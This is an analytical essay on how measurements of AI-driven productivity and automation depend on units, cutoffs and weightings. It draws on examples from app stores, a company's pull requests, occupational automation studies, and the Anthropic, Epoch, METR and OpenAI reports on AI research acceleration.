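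The number of new apps released each month on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, measured by the number of ratings, did not rise. The researchers also found no increase in downloads of new software on Google's Play Store or Chrome Web Store. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to discover and try them. The data cannot separate these explanations, and three months may be too short for users to find a good app.

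Demirer and colleagues also argue that the new apps did not serve niche tastes better, because the share of Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. This conclusion is too strong. The share that reached ten ratings fell by a third, from 21% to 14%, but if the number of new apps grew by more than half, more apps than before still found at least a small audience.

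### A company that doubled its code changes

The same question arises when a company sets a target for a middle-sized unit of work, such as the pull request. In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. The monthly average per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

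AI may not have caused all of the increase, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. He and colleagues' main estimate, which compares developers within the same month, is that AI raised output by 46%. Other methods gave average effects between 14% and 42%. The gain grew over many months of use, which may be one reason short trials find smaller gains.

The obvious way to meet such a target without doing more work is to split each change in two. He and colleagues looked for this and found that the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. Developers could still have split some changes if AI made their code longer. In METR's 2025 trial, developers produced 47% more lines per hour of expected work when they could use AI. At that rate, a 35-line change would grow to 51 lines with the same functionality. But routine splitting would probably have reduced the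 number of files per pull request, which did not fall.

Each human reviewer's load doubled, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to completion, which supports Demirer and colleagues' explanation that human work slows later stages.

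Failures can become more numerous even when their share of all changes is stable. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, so quality did not seem to suffer, but He et al. estimate that AI use multiplied each developer's reversals by 1.4 and total pull requests by 1.8. A developer who once made 100 pull requests, two of them reversals, would now make 180, 2.8 of them reversals. The number of reversals would rise by 40%, while their share would fall from 2% to about 1.6%.

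People also reverse only the mistakes they notice, and fewer people were now looking for them. They may fix a mistake with a new change instead of reversing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but the records do not show whether the bugs were old or came from AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. Code that stays in place can still be hard to maintain, much as the code in METR's earlier sample passed its tests but was not ready to use. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly.

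Records from other companies are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output. These figures are second-hand, but customers would be more likely to notice bugs and incidents than reversals.

Measured rates of human review also depend on the unit of analysis. In a study of open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and that the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. A project needs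 the unweighted figure to know how much of its code people have read, but the weighted figure better describes how a typical contributor works.

METR also tried to measure the effect of AI on a whole research organisation in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using company data that Anthropic mostly did not allow it to publish. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It covers the whole company's combined work, but much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not show how much faster the models are improving at work that is harder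 to score.

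## Usage records and task lists as measures of automation

Forecasts of how much work machines could take over also depend on the size of the unit researchers rate. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne rated whole occupations and put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn started from the tasks individual workers said they did and put the figure at 9%.

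### Whole occupations or workers' tasks

Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, read official descriptions of 70 occupations and marked each as automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model relating these marks to nine features of an occupation, such as its need for originality, negotiation or manual dexterity, and used it to estimate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations in the study. They counted jobs as high-risk if their occupation had a probability above 70%.

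This method gives everyone with the same job title the same probability. Arntz and colleagues objected that people with the same title do different work. For example, Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping and accounting clerks a probability of 98%, but an international survey of adult skills found that only 24% of these clerks did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Arntz and colleagues estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with the tasks US workers reported in that survey, and used the result to give each worker a separate probability. They kept the 70% cut-off.

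With a 70% cut-off for high risk, rating workers separately can change the number of high-risk jobs even when the average risk stays the same. Suppose an occupation has ten workers and a rating of 75%, so all ten jobs count as high-risk. If six of the workers are really at 60% and four at 97.5%, the average is still 75%, but only four jobs pass the cut-off. Separate ratings can also raise the count, because an occupation rated at 65% has no high-risk jobs but may include workers above 70%. Frey and Osborne's occupations clustered near the two extremes, whereas most of Arntz and colleagues' workers fell in the middle, so few passed 70%.

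The 9% figure was built on Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and therefore on the same 70 judgments as the 47%, so it is not an independent check. Critics of this task-based estimate also point out that it used workers' education and income, so two people doing identical work could get different risks. The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, which blurs the differences between jobs and probably pushed the predictions towards the middle. PwC applied another task-based method to the same survey in 2017 and got 38% for the United States. A 2018 OECD study of 32 countries by Nedelkoska and Quintini found an average of 14%. Task-based estimates therefore differ from one another almost as much as 47% differs from 9%, so moving from occupations to tasks doesn't explain the whole gap.

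All these studies assessed what machines could technically do. None of them predicted job losses, which also depend on costs, laws and the new work that automation creates.

### What a conversation counts as

Usage records show what people ask AI to do. For its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) had its model Claude analyse anonymised records from November 2025. Some came from the Claude.ai app and others from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Claude matched each record to a task in O\*NET, the US government's database of about 1,000 occupations. It also judged, among other things, how long a person would have needed and whether the attempt succeeded.

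The success rate fell as tasks got longer. For single API calls, it reached 50% at tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours. In Claude.ai conversations, it fell much more slowly and reached 50% at about 19 hours, an estimate Anthropic got by extending the trend line beyond most of the data.

Anthropic suggests that the difference may come from people splitting the work as they go. A user asks for one piece, corrects it and asks for the next, so a conversation that covers 19 hours of work may contain twenty short requests with a human check after each. The whole conversation is then scored as one unit, although Claude handles one request at a time, often starting from a corrected result. The two figures measure different arrangements of people and AI, and neither is simply a more accurate measure of what Claude can do.

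The 19-hour figure is also fragile because it is an extrapolation, which depends on the slope of the line. If a line starts at 65% and falls by 0.8 points per hour (invented numbers), it reaches 50% after about 19 hours. At 0.6 points per hour it takes 25 hours, and at 1.0 it takes 15.

Usage records can also mislead because users choose the tasks, as Anthropic warns. Suppose Claude could do 20 of a company's 100 twenty-hour jobs. Staff who know its strengths bring it 30 of the jobs, including 15 that it can do. The records would show a 50% success rate on twenty-hour jobs, although Claude could do only a fifth of them. METR's time horizons avoid this problem because they come from a fixed set of tasks.

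Users also decide where one task ends and the next begins. A user who does a ten-hour job in one conversation adds one ten-hour task to the records, but splitting the same job equally across ten conversations adds ten one-hour tasks. If users learn to split up the long jobs that Claude fails at, the records will contain fewer failed long tasks, and the success rate on long tasks will rise even if Claude has not improved.

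Other figures from the report depend on the unit in the same way. Ten tasks out of more than 3,000 made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations, and one of them, fixing errors in software, made up 6%. In August 2025, conversations in which people handed a task over to Claude outnumbered those in which they worked on it together. By November, joint work led by 52% to 45%. Anthropic thinks that new features, such as the ability to create files, may have contributed to the change. Each conversation counts once, whether it replaced a minute of work or a day, so these percentages could be quite different if they were weighted by time.

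To estimate how much of each occupation Claude can do, Anthropic weighted tasks by Claude's success rate and by their importance to the job. A task that makes up 60% of a job counts for 30% if Claude succeeds at it half the time. By this measure, Claude could do a large part of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. Anthropic also worked out what would remain of a job without the tasks people bring to Claude. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep ticket sales and payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. This treats a job as a list of separable tasks, which may be wrong if the tasks depend on each other.

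### Tasks that need each other

Economists describe that dependence with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people do about σ% more of it relative to the other. Tasks are complements if σ is below 1, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other, and substitutes if σ is above 1. For a job with two tasks, let a be the share of working time that the first one takes, and let g₁ and g₂ be the number of times faster each becomes. Output per hour is then multiplied by

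(a × g₁^(σ−1) + (1 − a) × g₂^(σ−1))^(1 ÷ (σ−1))

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes g₁^a × g₂^(1−a).

A building surveyor might spend half the week visiting buildings and half writing reports. AI could make the writing ten times as fast without speeding up the visits.

| Elasticity | How the tasks relate | Output per hour | Time now spent on visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every report needs one visit | 1.8 times | 91% |
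| 0.5 | Complements | 2.3 times | 76% |
| 1 | In between | 3.2 times | 50% |
| 2 | Substitutes (reports from old photographs can replace visits) | 5.5 times | 9% |

Each task's speed is the same in every row, so a surveyor's employer could not use a study that timed the two tasks separately to predict which row to expect.

The choice matters a great deal in Anthropic's forecast of how much AI could add to US productivity growth:

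| What the forecast takes into account | Added growth per year |
|---|---|
| Neither failures nor complementary tasks | 1.8 percentage points |
| Failures | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Complementary tasks (elasticity 0.5) | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Both | 0.6 to 0.8 |

Over ten years, an extra 1.8 points a year would make output per hour about 20% higher, and an extra 0.6 to 0.8 points would make it 6% to 8% higher. Treating tasks as complements lowers the forecast more than counting every failure does. The two corrections overlap. If each reduced the forecast by the same proportion with or without the other, the bottom row would be about 0.4 to 0.6. They probably overlap because AI's errors in reports matter less once visits limit the surveyor's output.

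The elasticity of 0.5 is an assumption, and there may be no single right value, because elasticity depends on how finely the work is divided. Two halves of one report are almost perfect complements, since nobody wants half a report, whereas two whole reports may be substitutes if a client needs only one. A long list of small tasks therefore requires a lower elasticity than a short list of large ones, and using the same value for both will probably overestimate the gains on the long list.

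### A task list for AI research

Automation of AI research gets special attention because AI that improves AI could speed up everything else. The government's database is too coarse to measure this automation. For the occupation closest to AI researcher, it lists tasks such as analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which describes nearly everything an AI researcher does.

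Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposes a finer list of over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The "run" category, for example, includes a group of tasks about watching training runs, catching problems and getting the runs back on course. Epoch rated current AI on each task from 0 to 5. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close human direction. At 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result. At 5, it works with little or no human involvement.

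Epoch split a task if its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times, and it divided tasks more finely where they need research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method. This rule is sensible for finding out what AI cannot yet do, but less suitable for a headline percentage because it gives more entries to areas where progress is uneven or disputed. Suppose AI leads four of ten tasks, and one of the other six is "choose experiments". If Epoch splits that task into three, AI still leads four tasks, but now out of twelve, so the figure falls from 40% to 33% without any change in AI.

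The grouping also affects the count. Epoch considered organising the list by stage of model development but decided against it, partly because tasks such as writing code for experiments would have appeared under several stages. A count of entries would then have counted the same skill several times.

Epoch calls the ratings quite subjective and asks readers to report missing tasks. It also raises the problem that AI systems may not need to do everything that people do, which adding tasks would not solve. A model that can pass its findings directly to other models doesn't need to write a summary memo, and future systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. AI also creates work that older lists leave out, such as supervising several agents at once. Epoch criticises existing benchmarks for omitting work like coordinating five projects without a clear criterion for success,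 and a list of separate tasks could easily omit it too.

### What "26% of the work" means

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* used Epoch's scale in an "R&D Automation Index". IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into a tree with 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude judge assigned the level of automation.

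For August, the result was that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The same set of ratings supports several other headlines:

| Summary of the ratings | Result |
|---|---|
| Work that Claude does fully autonomously | 0% |
| Work that Claude at least leads (level 4 or above) | 26% |
| Work on which Claude at least collaborates (level 3 or above) | over 90% |
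| Average level, if the steps are equally large | between 3.0 and 3.3 out of 5 |

The rise from under 1% to 26% may look more abrupt than the underlying change, for the same reason that a strict pass mark can make an ability seem to emerge suddenly. If Claude's contribution to many tasks was just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement would have moved a quarter of the work past that threshold. The next improvement could also move much of the roughly two-thirds of the work now at level 3, or leave most of it there. The average level over time would help distinguish gradual improvement from a sudden jump.

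The weights could matter even more. Consider a small laboratory where AI leads only bug fixing:

| Kind of task | Tasks per month | Hours each | Does AI lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | 60 | 1 | Yes |
| Review a code change | 30 | 2 | No |
| Write up a result | 5 | 4 | No |
| Choose the next experiment | 5 | 8 | No |

AI leads 25% of the kinds of task, 60% of the tasks and 33% of the hours. Splitting bug fixing into bugs in data, training code and evaluations raises the first figure to 50%, or three of six kinds, and leaves the other two unchanged. At Anthropic, 26% of the 378 most detailed categories would be about 98 kinds of task, but 26% of the sampled tasks would be about 3,900 tasks, which could come from far fewer kinds. None of these weightings reflects importance. Choosing the next experiment might determine half of the laboratory's progress, but it makes up 5% of its tasks.

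Sampling from written records biases the index toward work that leaves a trace, so it may give too much weight to the kinds of work in which AI is already common. An agent that fixes bugs leaves a record of every change, while a researcher who drops a bad idea after a conversation over lunch may leave none. Having Claude rate its own contribution is another weakness, although a separate judge and a written scale should help. A direct check would be to have outside researchers rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then recalculate the index under several weightings.

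### Asking the staff

Anthropic had earlier relied partly on a survey of its own employees to argue, in its February 2026 risk report, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In a review published in May, METR agreed with this conclusion but thought the report's evidence did not support it. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse and badly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers.

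A coarse question can hide nearly all the progress toward automating a job. If a survey asks only whether a model could replace a junior researcher, the correct answer is "no" whether the model does 10% of the job or 90%. METR made the related point that the overall argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, so more finely graded answers would not make the survey reliable. Their answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a separate survey by METR (2026), the median answer was that AI tools had made people 3 times as fast, but had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR had expected speed to overstate value, since someone can finish many more tasks that were hardly worth doing before.

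### From faster tasks to faster progress

The gap is even wider between one person's work and a company's progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the pace of model improvement had doubled, a much smaller gain. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but the two figures could both be right. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast, and every project also needs the other 45% done at the old speed, output roughly doubles. For example, an experiment that takes an hour to set up instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run.

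Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. Their main benchmark measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When the analysis included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that these models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

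The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from other assumptions about how difficulty varies between test questions, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, but readers cannot check this judgment against the evidence Anthropic withheld.

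Reporting against a cutoff caused problems here too. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

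Counts of code are easier to collect than polls or benchmark trends, but interpreting them requires a model of the whole job. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argues that this implies researchers' total output more than doubled, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. In the surveyor's formula, an elasticity of 1 means that people keep spending the same share of their time on coding, so eight times as much code means coding is eight times as fast. If coding was half the job, total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8, but if it was a quarter of the job, the factor is only 1.7. More verbose code would lower both numbers. The later stages also matter, as they did for the GitHub developers whose coding activity grew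 far more than their releases. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the text produced by the company's coding agents into the categories of Epoch's task list. Output had grown in every category since January, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. The amount of text is an odd measure for this comparison, because a program can run to thousands of lines while a decision to cancel a project takes one sentence. Even if agents made half of OpenAI's plans, planning might still be a tiny share of what they write.

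OpenAI's researchers used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. This figure measures how long agents ran, so a slow agent or one that repeats a failed attempt raises it. Success rates are more informative, and they generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes from these rates. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 20 fail and 40 are unclear, the reported rate is 67%, while the true rate could be from 40% to 80%. People also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If 60% of all tasks of that length succeeded, agents would have completed fewer than 30% of them unaided.

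The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups its measures into inputs, process and outputs. Inputs include agent use, its cost relative to human labour, and how researchers spend their time. Process covers research activity and researchers' own views of AI. Outputs are lines of code changed, experiments, and OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Only the index describes the models the company is trying to improve. Code and experiments are outputs of researchers' daily work, but they are also inputs to building a better model. OpenAI had noted in September that the number of experiments per researcher rose while its computing power was also growing.

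*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the multi-hour research tasks in the November results. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. The overall success rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks. At these rates, a team that gave agents 90 checks and 10 inference tasks would see 74% succeed, while a team that gave them 10 checks and 90 inference tasks would see 30% succeed.

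OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. This shift would also affect any index that weights tasks by the time people spend on them. The surveyor spent half the week on reports before AI and, with an elasticity of 0.5, spends 24% of it on them afterwards. The automated share of the job would therefore be 24% in an index based on current hours and 50% in one based on the old hours.
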